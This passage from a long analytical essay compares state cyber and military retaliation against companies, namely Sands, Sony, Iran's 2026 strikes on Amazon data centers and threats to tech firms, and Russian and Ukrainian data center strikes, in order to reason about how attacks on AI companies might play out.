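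Sands kept quiet about the extent of the damage until the investigation appeared in December 2014, according to The Hill's *Iranian hackers downed Adelson's casino empire*. The official attribution came in February 2015, when Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told senators that Iran was responsible (*Opening Statement to Worldwide Threat Assessment Hearing*, 2015). He counted this attack and North Korea's on Sony as the first destructive cyberattacks by states on American soil. Less than a year before the Sands attack, the NSA had reported in its briefing that it had no indication Iran was planning an attack like Shamoon on an American target, though it could not rule one out.

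Clapper gave no motive, so the link to Adelson's remarks is an inference, but a strong one. The hackers left a message saying that encouraging the use of weapons of mass destruction "is a crime," according to GGB News. The message, as reported, did not mention centrifuges. The hackers also posted a picture of Adelson with the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and a map showing flames at the company's American casinos.

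The timing also counts against Stuxnet as the motive. By the time of the attack on Las Vegas Sands, four years had passed since the damage at Natanz, the bank attacks had stopped, and Iran had signed an interim nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers in November 2013. A government seeking revenge for Stuxnet would hardly have waited until then. Anderson and Sadjadpour point out that Iran's president does not control its hackers, so the people who ordered the attack may not have shared the negotiators' priorities. Khamenei's outburst doesn't prove that he ordered it either, since he was calling on Washington to silence Adelson.

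The hackers destroyed Sands's property in response to something Adelson had said, so the attack was not retaliation in kind. It shows that a company can become a target because of its owner's politics, even if its business has nothing to do with the dispute. An AI executive who publicly urges an attack on a rival state could expose a laboratory in the same way.

### Reacting or choosing its moments?

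Scholars disagree about whether these attacks are part of a wider pattern of Iranian retaliation. Anderson and Sadjadpour think they are, and compare the attacks on Aramco and the banks to the failed assassinations of Israeli officials that Iran apparently attempted in Georgia, India and Thailand after its nuclear scientists were killed. INSS (2024), an Israeli security think tank, likewise describes much of Iran's cyber activity as reactive and says that Iran first built up its capabilities largely in response to Stuxnet. A commentator in The Cipher Brief complained that Americans tend to start the story with Shamoon and so mistake Iran's retaliation for a first strike.

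Restrained replies like this are common between rivals. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, quote a large quantitative study that found states tend to respond only to lower-level cyber incidents, usually tit for tat and without trying to dominate the other side. They add that no state had publicly answered another state's cyberattack with physical force. But they expect this restraint to hold mainly in peacetime, and warn that cyberattacks could make war more likely in an acute crisis.

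The main dissent is the Belfer Center's *Rational Not Reactive* (2021), which argues that the tit-for-tat story has serious theoretical and empirical flaws. Its chief example is from January 2020, when the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Suleimani and American experts expected a retaliatory cyberattack that never came. The paper suggests that the experts were thinking of Iran's early attacks, some nearly a decade old, and assuming that Iran shared Washington's view of cyberattacks as a tool of retaliation.

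INSS, by contrast, says that Iran did respond to Suleimani's death with cyber operations. The Belfer paper relies on public reports and acknowledges that it may have missed secret or failed operations. Its argument is mostly about later years, so it does little to weaken the NSA's statement about the banks. It is a better argument against using the 2012 attacks to predict what Iran, or anyone else, will do.

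Iran's behavior after the 2015 nuclear deal doesn't establish whether its earlier attacks were retaliation for Stuxnet. Anderson and Sadjadpour observe that disruptive attacks between Iran and the United States became less common after the deal, which is consistent with Iran having retaliated for sabotage. But the deal also brought relief from sanctions, which could explain the decline equally well.

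Iran's capabilities probably shaped its choice of targets as much as its grievances did. About two years passed between the damage at Natanz and the first attacks on the banks, and Iran spent part of that time building the means to respond. Anderson and Sadjadpour judge that even then, its hackers usually could not breach well-secured American government networks and looked for softer targets. They were able to attack banks' public websites and an oil company's office PCs.

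## What does North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures show?

In November 2014, nine months after the attack on Las Vegas Sands, hackers wrecked much of the computer network of Sony Pictures Entertainment, a Hollywood studio owned by Japan's Sony Corporation. The United States blamed North Korea, which had been objecting for months to one of the studio's comedies. After threats, the studio withdrew the film for a week. A weak state had coerced a private company in a much stronger state, and the American government had to decide in public how serious this was and how to respond.

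### A protest, a warning and an intrusion

In *The Interview*, the CIA recruits a talk-show host and his producer to assassinate Kim Jong-un, North Korea's leader. Sony posted the first trailer on June 11, 2014. On June 27 North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations complained to the secretary-general that distributing the film was "the most undisguised terrorism and an act of war," according to DeSimone and Horton's *Sony's Nightmare Before Christmas* (2017). They think the phrase was less absurd in Pyongyang than it sounded abroad, because North Korea's constitution enshrines the Kim family's authority and smugglers were already bringing foreign films into the country.

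Sony Corporation's chief executive, Kazuo Hirai, was uneasy too. He asked for changes, including a milder version of Kim's death, and the editing delayed the release from October to Christmas Day.

In October North Korea wrote to the US National Security Council, warning of "due retaliation" against those behind the film. The letter appears in Shields (2018), *Criminal Complaint*, an FBI agent's sworn affidavit. By then the hackers had been researching the studio and the film's actors for weeks. The malware they eventually used contained the names of about 10,000 Sony computers, which Shields took as a sign that they had spent a long time exploring the network unnoticed.

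### What the hackers destroyed and leaked

On Friday, November 21, Sony executives received an email demanding money and threatening that the studio would be "bombarded as a whole." On Monday morning, employees found a skeleton on their screens and threats from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace.

The best count of the damage comes from Fortune (2015), which reported that the malware wiped 3,262 of Sony's 6,797 PCs and 837 of its 1,555 servers, or about half of each. The FBI has said only that the attack disabled thousands of computers. Shields reports that Sony disconnected 7,500 to 8,000 workstations to stop the malware from spreading. That is more than Fortune's total number of PCs for the whole company, so the two sources evidently counted differently.

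A former employee told Slate (2015) that "everything was down." The phone directory and voicemail disappeared, and the cafeteria took only cash. The studio handed out 190 BlackBerrys and fetched old machines from storage to print checks.

The hackers claimed to have taken 100 terabytes of data. DeSimone and Horton estimate that they released roughly 200 gigabytes, or 0.2% of the claimed total. That was enough to do a great deal of harm, because it included unreleased films, salaries, medical records and the private emails of Amy Pascal, who ran the studio's film business. Elkind (2015) reports in *Sony Pictures* that a data protection firm found the Social Security numbers of 47,426 people in unprotected files.

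Sony put the final cost of the attack at $41 million in its own accounts. It had first reported $15 million for the last quarter of 2014 (TechCentral.ie's *Sony hack cost $15m, earnings unaffected*), then forecast $35 million for the financial year ending in March 2015 (CIO's *Hack to cost Sony $35 million in IT repairs*). The final figure mostly covers investigation and repairs, and leaves out later lawsuits, lost film income and damage to the studio's reputation. Sony Pictures could afford this cost, as it had taken in more than $8 billion the year before.

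### How the film was withdrawn and then released

The Guardians of Peace first mentioned *The Interview* on December 8, two weeks after the attack, when they told Sony to stop showing "the movie of terrorism." On December 16 they threatened any cinema that screened it and told people to remember September 11, 2001. The Department of Homeland Security said it had no credible intelligence of a plot. All five big American cinema chains dropped the film anyway, and on December 17 Sony canceled the Christmas release and said it had no other plans for the film.

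Fear was only part of the reason. At least 150 independent theaters still wanted the film, Elkind reports, but Sony hoped the big chains would change their minds and knew they would refuse a film already available online. Another studio, New Regency, dropped its own thriller about North Korea.

Two days later President Obama said that Sony had "made a mistake." The studio was already looking for an online distributor, but internet companies were afraid of becoming the next target. Google and Microsoft agreed to carry the film after strengthening their defenses. It went online on December 24 and opened in more than 300 independent theaters the next day. No theater was attacked. *The Interview* became Sony's best-selling digital release up to that time, although it lost money.

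Destroying half of the studio's computers did not stop the film. One of the servers that the hackers disabled held a copy, but Sony evidently had others. The wide release collapsed only when the hackers threatened the cinemas, whose computers were working normally. The damage at Sony had made an anonymous threat believable. An AI company with safe copies of its model weights could still be vulnerable if an attacker frightened the businesses that host or sell its models.

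### Was it really North Korea?

Private security firms pointed to North Korea within about ten days, because the attack resembled one on South Korean banks and broadcasters in March 2013. The FBI agreed on December 19 and gave three reasons in the US Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*. The malware shared code and methods with earlier North Korean malware, it communicated with internet addresses that North Korea was known to use, and the tools were similar to those used in the 2013 attack. The FBI said it had further evidence but had to protect its sources.

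Many experts doubted the FBI's finding that North Korea was responsible, since hackers can copy one another's code and plant false clues. According to Elkind, the skeptics also wondered why the attackers had taken so long to mention the film and how North Koreans could have found their way around Sony's network so skillfully. Norse, a security company, blamed laid-off Sony employees and spent three hours presenting its case to the FBI, which rejected it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that he was "deeply skeptical" of the FBI's announcement. Kevin Mandia, whose firm investigated the attack for Sony, said that once the president had endorsed the finding, the public was deciding whether to believe him.

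Better evidence came out in January 2015, when the New York Times reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, and that what it collected there had helped persuade Obama to name North Korea (Las Vegas Review-Journal's *NSA hacking since 2010 led US to blame N. Korea*). Schneier had changed his mind by that September. Norse came to accept that North Korea was responsible, but still said that former employees had helped.

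The most detailed public evidence is the FBI affidavit of 2018, which drew on about 100 search warrants covering some 1,000 email and social media accounts. It describes a Facebook user called "Andoson David" who looked up the film and its actors and sent malware to people connected with it. Investigators linked this account to others opened from North Korean internet addresses, and eventually to Park Jin Hyok, a programmer at a North Korean front company. No court has tested these allegations, but they answer the skeptics' question about the film, because "Andoson David" was researching *The Interview* on September 2, more than three months before the hackers mentioned it in public.

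North Korea still denies the attack, but the evidence against it is now strong. The US government had to decide how to respond long before most of that evidence was public. It could name a culprit in 25 days partly because it had already had access to North Korea's networks for four years, though that access did not prevent the attack. A government without such access to its rival might take much longer to learn who had sabotaged an AI company, or might have to act on weaker evidence.

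### Vandalism or war?

Obama promised on December 19 to "respond proportionally" at a time and place of his choosing, according to CNN's *President Obama's End-of-Year Press Conference* (2014). In an interview broadcast two days later, he called the attack a very expensive act of "cyber vandalism," not an act of war (Washington Examiner).

Senator John McCain replied that the president had failed to recognize "a new form of warfare" (Terbush, *John McCain*). The Washington Times (2014) reported that other lawmakers thought the response was too weak and would invite more attacks. An essay in Foreign Policy (2014) argued that Obama had gained nothing by playing down a destructive attack by a foreign state, except perhaps less pressure to retaliate. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that his own White House had called the attack a "serious national security matter."

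The two camps were closer on policy than their language suggests. McCain wanted the country to "react vigorously," but the measure he named, in remarks quoted by SecurityWeek, was to reimpose sanctions. The administration announced new sanctions on January 2, and prosecutors charged Park in 2018. ("Act of war" was a political label in this argument. International law has its own tests for when a state may use force.)

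DeSimone and Horton note that Obama promised a proportional response, not retaliation in kind. They doubt that the United States could have deterred the Sony attack by threatening to respond in kind, because Washington was unlikely to adopt a policy of attacking private companies and North Korea had no private industry to attack. Only the first obstacle would apply in a dispute with China, which has plenty of AI companies.

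### Who turned off North Korea's internet?

North Korea's internet connections began to fail within hours of Obama's press conference. On December 22, Dyn Research, a monitoring company, measured a complete outage of nine hours and 31 minutes, and the connections failed again for about half an hour the next day (Keneally (2014), in *North Korean Internet Crashes for Second Time in Two Days*). Another shutdown on December 27 lasted at least two hours, according to *N. Korea suffers another Internet shutdown* (2014).

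North Korea blamed the United States. Many Americans also suspected their government, especially after a State Department spokeswoman said that some of its responses "will be seen, some may not be seen." She later said she had not meant to hint at anything.

Two senior American officials then anonymously denied it to Bridis and Lederman (2015), in *US did not 'hack back' against North Korea*. Their denial deserves some weight because the government had a reason to keep quiet. Obama's homeland security adviser had just agreed in public that leaving adversaries guessing could be useful.

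In March 2015 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the outage was retaliation for the attack on Sony, but he did not say who had carried it out (The Japan Times (2015)). He also said there had been "some cyber-responses to North Korea." Unnamed sources told the Daily Beast, in a report summarized by Yonhap News Agency (2015), that the United States had carried out limited cyber operations against North Korea but that these did not cause the outage. Their account may reconcile McCaul's remarks with the officials' denial.

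Almost anyone could have knocked North Korea offline, because the country had only four networks, all of which reached the outside world through one Chinese provider. Dyn's Doug Madory told AFP (2014) that he had no direct evidence of an attack, and that if there was one, the list of possible culprits was "immense." Several hacker groups claimed responsibility, but Associated Press' *NKorea outage a case study in online uncertainties* (2014) found their claims hard to assess.

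The North Korean outage may not have been caused by an attack. Dyn noted that a power failure could have produced the same pattern. North Korea's connections had failed for a day and a half in March 2013, and they failed about 15 more times between January and early May 2015, or roughly once every nine days. On a network that unreliable, an outage soon after an American threat could be a coincidence, although a total outage lasting nine hours was probably less common than a brief failure.

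The cause of the outage remains unknown, and the little available evidence suggests the United States was not responsible. If someone intended the outage as punishment, it was a poor way to send a message, because North Korea could not be sure who was behind it. It would also have done less harm than a similar outage elsewhere, because North Korea depends so little on the internet.

### Would an AI company be treated the same way?

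North Korea attacked Sony over a film, so the attack was not retaliation for sabotage. It looks more like the preventive sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. The North Korean government decided that the unreleased film threatened its survival, protested, sent a private warning and then attacked the company making it.

By that standard the attack achieved little. It kept *The Interview* out of most American cinemas, but Sony still released the film online by Christmas Day, the planned opening date. Activists later sent thousands of copies into North Korea by balloon.

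DeSimone and Horton note that the threats stopped after the president and the FBI named North Korea, which may mean that public blame had some effect. But Sony had given in two days earlier, so the hackers may have thought they had won. The accusation and the sanctions did not persuade the group to stop hacking. According to the affidavit, it went on to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and to create the WannaCry malware that spread around the world in 2017.

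How the United States would respond to an attack on a leading AI company probably depends on what the attackers damaged. If they wiped office computers and leaked executives' emails but left the company's models intact, the case would closely resemble Sony's. Nobody would have died, and the surveys by Shandler and colleagues suggest that the public would not demand military action. The United States would most likely respond by publicly blaming the attacker and imposing sanctions.

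Ruining a major training run would be more serious than the attack on Sony. It could cost far more than $41 million, and a rival state would gain ground in a competition that matters to both governments, whereas North Korea gained no such advantage by damaging a film studio. An American president would find it harder to call the sabotage vandalism, even if it killed nobody. The 2014 response is almost no guide to a missile strike on a data center, because such a strike would be so different from what happened to Sony.

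The attacker's identity would matter too. The United States traded very little with North Korea, so sanctions cost it almost nothing. Sanctions on China would cost far more, and China could retaliate against far more American interests than North Korea could. A president might therefore have trouble finding a response that did more good than harm, even if he or she took an attack on an AI company much more seriously than the one on Sony.

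## How has Iran used American technology companies as targets in the 2026 war?

Iran has attacked and threatened American technology companies during the 2026 war, but little of this was retaliation in kind. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts, and their strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at Gulf states that host American forces. By March 2 its drones had damaged three data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet. Iranian officials have since threatened many more technology companies, and hackers linked to Iran have wiped tens of thousands of devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment.

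### Drones at Amazon's data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into "availability zones," so that a fault in one zone should leave the others working. On the afternoon of March 1, unidentified objects struck a data center in one of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates, causing "sparks and fire," according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Customers also reported trouble in a second zone, and about 60 services failed. The Stack reported that a zone in Bahrain went offline the next day.

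Amazon did not blame drones at first, but by March 3 it had confirmed that they had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged equipment there (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The outages disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. According to Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), this was apparently the first time anyone had deliberately bombed data centers in a war.

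The Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Iranian news agency Fars said Iran had struck the site in Bahrain "to identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work, which suggests that Iran wasn't sure what the site did.

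Part of the accusation is true. Kahn notes that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for certain intelligence tasks. But this does not show that any of that work ran in the three damaged buildings, and outsiders do not know whether the strikes affected it. Amazon declined to comment on the claim.

The direct hits on two Amazon sites in one country were probably deliberate. The Bahrain case is less certain, because the drone struck only near the site. Iran may have aimed at the site and missed, or it may have aimed at something else and claimed the damage afterward.

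### The data that Amazon could not recover

In April a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline. At the end of the month, AWS said neither region could support customers' applications, and it suspended billing, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

On September 15 Amazon acknowledged that some of the data was permanently lost. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that Amazon could not restore anything customers had kept only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* puts the loss at two facilities, which is too low because the Bahrain region had several zones. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its backup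 arrangements could withstand. Separate zones protect well against a fire or a power failure, but a war can damage several of them.

Most customers had already moved elsewhere by then, using backups or copying data they could still reach. An AI developer with a copy of its weights in another country would still have to find computing capacity to run the model. Justin Copie, who runs a company that partners with Amazon, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce that capacity is.

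Amazon could easily absorb the damage. Its cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the strikes, and the company has committed $220 billion to capital spending this year. The strikes probably hurt its customers in the Gulf more than Amazon, the company Iran was accusing.

### A bank for a bank

On the night of March 10 to 11, a missile hit a Tehran building belonging to the state-owned Bank Sepah, Iran's oldest bank. Iranian media said the attack killed bank employees. ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the site an administrative building, while American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat* calls it the bank's digital security center and w.media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026) calls it a data center. The bank reportedly pays the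 salaries of Iranian soldiers and the Revolutionary Guards, which would give an attacker a military reason to hit it.

Within hours, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a spokesman for Iran's military command, said that "the enemy is forcing our hand" and threatened banks and economic interests linked to the United States and Israel. Two days later a drone hit Dubai's international financial center, home to banks such as Goldman Sachs, and slightly damaged one building.

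Iran came closest to retaliating in kind when it cited the attack on its own bank as the reason for threatening similar targets, and a drone then hit a banking district. The drone slightly damaged one building, which doesn't prove that its operators were aiming at a bank.

The threat quickly spread beyond banks to technology companies. Iran's Tasnim news agency published a list of possible targets that included the offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia in the Gulf and Israel, according to RTHK's *Iran warns US-Israeli banks to be 'future targets'* (2026). Tasnim said the conflict had become "infrastructure warfare," a term broad enough to justify attacking almost any large business.

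### The attack on Stryker

That same morning, hackers wiped computers and phones at Michigan-based Stryker. The group Handala claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and to have taken 50 terabytes of data (SecureWorld's *Iran-Linked Hacktivist Group Hits Stryker in Destructive Wiper Attack*). It also said it had forced the company to close offices in 79 countries.

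The lower counts are more believable, partly because Handala had an obvious reason to exaggerate. According to the security company SOCRadar, a source familiar with the investigation told the news site BleepingComputer that the hackers wiped nearly 80,000 devices. That is about 40% of Handala's figure. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) also reports tens of thousands. Because the hackers used no malware, this was a wiper attack only in its effect. Some of the gap may come from private phones, since unnamed employees said on social media that the hackers had wiped those too.

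Stryker could not take orders, ship or manufacture normally for weeks, and Healthcare Dive reports that it did not restore operations until the first week of April. The attack affected some orders from Britain's National Health Service, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Stryker said its medical devices remained safe to use, and its *Customer Updates* (2026) reported no evidence that the hackers had reached customers' or suppliers' systems.

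The company told investors on April 9 that it was fully operational again. It said the attack had materially affected its first-quarter results but probably would not materially affect its full-year results, MassDevice reported. An AI company that lost several weeks might not recover as fully, because a rival could release a better model in the meantime.

Forrester's *The Stryker Attack* reports that Handala presented the attack on Stryker as a response to the conflict between the United States and Iran. That motive would fit an attack on almost any American company. Security researchers link Handala to Iran, and the US government later seized the group's websites, but neither fact establishes who in Tehran, if anyone, chose Stryker.

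The wiping began a few hours after the missile hit Bank Sepah. Hackers usually need longer than that to get so far into a large company's network, so the bank strike may have affected when they acted, but it probably didn't give them the idea.

### Eighteen companies and a deadline

On March 31 the Revolutionary Guards threatened eighteen companies, saying they would attack a company facility "for every assassination in Iran," starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day. They told employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometer to evacuate. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) lists the companies. Seven make chips, computers or network equipment (Nvidia, Intel, Apple, Dell, HP, IBM and Cisco), and five are software or internet companies (Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Palantir). The others are Boeing,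 GE, Tesla, the bank JP Morgan, Spire Solution and G42.

The Guards said that American technology and AI companies were "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets." This charge was more serious than Tasnim's because it accused the companies of helping to kill people. It has some basis for certain companies. News organizations have widely reported that Palantir, which sells data analysis software to Western militaries, helped with targeting in the war. But the Guards published no evidence with the list tying all eighteen companies to assassinations.

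Some omissions from the Guards' list are hard to explain by their own reasoning. According to Kahn, several news organizations reported that the US military used Claude to identify targets in Iran, yet neither Anthropic nor Amazon, whose cloud runs Claude, was on the list. Several listed companies have offices or data centers in the Gulf, so the Guards may have considered what they could reach as much as who had helped the US military.

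The list also included G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. So the Guards were prepared to treat a Gulf company with American partners like an American company.

The next company to suffer was Amazon, which was not on the list. It lost its second zone in Bahrain in April.

### What happened to the Gulf's AI plans?

Later in April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, an AI computing cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies. They published a video of a map that purported to show its location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops, so a strike meant for one could hit the other.

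Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus that the UAE announced during a visit by President Trump in 2025. The first phase should cost $30 billion and reach one gigawatt. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from September, the government originally planned a single ten-square-mile site. Four people familiar with the plans said the campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses and underground construction, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains.

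G42 said work was going ahead as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. This is consistent with the accounts of Reuters' sources, two of whom expected the first phase to continue with some added protection. Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a final plan or how much the changes would cost.

Spreading out the chips would reduce the delay that one strike could inflict on the whole project, which is b in the lead sum from earlier. But the UAE would have more places to defend, and the project would depend more on the links between sites.

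Investors have not abandoned the region. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026), written for a UAE-based newspaper, reports that speakers at a June forum said major companies "aren't going to walk away." Cheap energy and abundant funding still attract builders. But the Council on Foreign Relations points to rising insurance costs and argues that no cloud company in the Gulf can credibly promise customers that the disruption won't recur.

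### Rezaei's threat to AI data centers

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but it collapsed within days. In October Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned that Iran would attack the region's data centers, AI facilities and cables if heavy fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). PressTV, the state broadcaster, titled its interview with him *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets, including data centers* (2026).

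Rezaei went further on CNN on November 30. In *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, Cook (2026) quotes him as saying that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" and that attacking these sites could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century." In *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, Landymore (2026) quotes him as saying, "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers." His "also" implies that he did not count the Amazon sites as AI data centers, and Landymore does not count them as such either.

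Rezaei almost certainly overstated the economic damage. The first phase of Stargate UAE costs about a seventh of what Amazon has committed to capital spending in 2026, and an Emirati company leads the project. AWS's revenue reached a record even after it lost an entire region in Bahrain. Frightened investors could drive the stock market down by more than the value of the wrecked buildings, but a crash on the scale of the Great Depression would take much more than the loss of some sites in the Gulf.

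It is also unclear what would trigger the attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran’s top security official threatens ‘economic crisis’ if US restarts war* reports that the United States was maintaining a naval blockade, which Iran considers an act of war, and still carrying out occasional strikes that it called limited or defensive. Rezaei evidently meant something larger. The vague threshold lets Iran decide later what would count, but it also makes it easier for the United States to cross it by mistake.

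### Had anyone struck Iran's computing first?

Iran's attacks are retaliation in kind only if someone first attacked the same sort of asset in Iran. The order of events supports this for the threat against banks but not for the strikes on Amazon.

| Date in 2026 | Iran's action or threat | Iran's reason or condition | Earlier strike on similar assets in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Drones damage three Amazon sites | Amazon's support for the US military | None that Iran cited |
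| March 11 | Threat to American- and Israeli-linked banks | The strike on Bank Sepah | Bank Sepah, hours earlier |
| March 31 | Threat to 18 companies | Assassinations in Iran | Bank Sepah, if the building housed computer systems |
| October–November | Threat to AI data centers in the region | Any return to full-scale war | Sharif University, on April 6 |

Drones first hit Amazon a day into the war. Iran justified the attack by complaining about Amazon's work for the American military and did not mention an earlier strike on an Iranian data center. Such a strike may have gone unreported, but Iran would have had every reason to cite it.

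The best-documented strike on Iranian AI came on April 6, six days after the threat against the eighteen companies, so it cannot have prompted that threat. An airstrike hit a computing facility at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, and an economics professor told visiting Associated Press reporters that all the university's web services were down (Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026)). Iranian state media said the data center supported the country's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The university's president blamed the United States and Israel and said the attack had destroyed servers and decades of research data.

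The professor and the university's president both described heavy damage, but the claim that the facility was important to Iranian AI comes only from state media. The facility's purpose is also disputed. The professor called Sharif "a purely academic institution," while Israel said it was targeting alleged military infrastructure at Iranian universities. Ramezani (2026), in *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, warns that research with both civilian and military uses can expose a university to attack. The Revolutionary Guards made a similar argument about Amazon, whose cloud serves banks and delivery apps as well as the Pentagon.

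Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said his country's knowledge was "not embedded in concrete to be destroyed by bombs" (Middle East Eye). This is a fair description of the staff, who can work elsewhere, but not of data that existed only on the ruined servers.

By the time Rezaei threatened AI data centers, Iran could therefore say that it had lost one of its own. But in the reported interviews he tied the threat to a new American attack on Iran, whatever its target. If the United States bombed only missile bases and Iran responded by destroying an AI data center, that would not be retaliation in kind.

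The Amazon sites differ in two further ways from the AI assets that a sabotaged state would want to hit. First, they were general cloud facilities, and there is no public evidence that anyone was training a frontier model in them. Destroying them did little to slow American AI. Second, they were in the UAE and Bahrain, not in the United States or Israel, much as Aramco was in Saudi Arabia. Iran could reach the Gulf with drones but had to use hackers to reach a company in Michigan.

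## What happened when Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centers?

In September 2026 Russia began striking data centers in Kyiv. In October Ukraine hit five data centers in Russia, and its president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called this a response in kind. It is the closest known case of a state openly striking an enemy's data centers because the enemy had struck its own. But the two countries were in the fifth year of a full-scale war, and Ukraine was not retaliating for an attack on an AI project, since the Kyiv sites mainly carried internet traffic and hosted websites. Russia kept hitting Ukrainian data centers afterward, most recently overnight into December 2.

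### Russia's strikes on Kyiv

On September 23, Russian drones damaged data centers and telecommunications sites in Kyiv. About 100,000 households in and around the capital had trouble getting online, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*. Pautina, an internet provider, temporarily lost nearly half its network. Another provider, Utels, reconnected most of its customers within about two hours.

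More strikes followed over the next week. One on September 25 damaged a data center owned by the telecommunications company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The next day, a strike forced the hosting company Cosmonova to shut its data center and interrupted several television channels. InternetUA's *Хмарні мішені* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the September attacks, adds that Russia destroyed the Ukrainian facilities of the web host MiroHost and that the Parkovy data center stopped working after repeated hits. LB.ua's *Відкриття скриньки Пандори* (2026) describes failures in banking, logistics, the eHealth system and Diia, the app Ukrainians use for government services.

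Reporters disagree about how many data centers Russia hit. Antoniuk counted at least six in late September, The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) counted at least eight by October 8, and InternetUA counted about ten during September. The counts cover slightly different periods, and some sites may appear under more than one name. Internet providers often keep their equipment in another company's building, so a list of affected companies can be longer than a list of damaged buildings.

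### Intelligence hub or "digital detox"?

Russia's Defense Ministry said the data centers were helping the Ukrainian military. On September 23, it claimed to have hit two facilities that supported Ukraine's Defense Ministry and its intelligence and security agencies. Antoniuk notes that nobody could independently verify this and that Ukraine had not confirmed either hit. A week later, the Russian ministry announced a strike on De Novo, a cloud company, and called its site one of the main internet traffic exchange points serving Ukraine's armed forces (Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026)).

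Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that the sites were "critical civilian infrastructure" and that people needed the internet to receive warnings of incoming missiles and drones. Both governments could be right about the same building. An army that uses commercial networks shares them with households, banks and television channels. (Whether military use makes such a site a lawful target is a separate question.)

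The ministry weakened its own case on September 27 when it captioned a drone picture "Digital detox" and added "Mandatory!" in a social media post that Meduza reproduced. The joke makes sense only if the strikes were meant to keep ordinary people offline. A social media post is poor evidence of the commanders' intentions, but this one fits the view of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026), the institute thought that the Kremlin had suffered setbacks on the battlefield and was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine, including by weakening its economy.

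### Ukraine's reply

Hyatt (2026), in *Putin orders Russian data centers to reserve capacity*, reports that Zelensky threatened to retaliate against Russian data centers before Ukraine struck any. Overnight into October 8, fifteen days after the first big strike on Kyiv, drones started a fire at a data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. It belongs to Yandex, which is often compared to Google and also runs taxis, food delivery, payments and a large cloud business. The Moscow Times called this the first confirmed strike on Russian data infrastructure since the 2022 invasion.

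The intended target was unclear at first. The data center shares its site with a machine-tool plant that Britain has sanctioned since 2024 over its work for Russia's defense sector. In *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, Antoniuk (2026) noted that Ukraine could have been aiming at the data center, the plant or both.

Within days, Zelensky removed most of the doubt about whether Ukraine had hit the first Yandex data center deliberately. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, adding that Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centers and was still doing so. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) quoted this remark on October 12. By then drones had hit two more Yandex sites, which made it implausible that all three strikes were stray shots at a factory.

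Ukraine could reply this quickly partly because Russia was announcing its strikes, so Ukraine did not have to work out who had attacked Kyiv. A government whose training run had failed for no obvious reason might still be looking for the cause after fifteen days.

Strikes on Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and the social network VKontakte came next.

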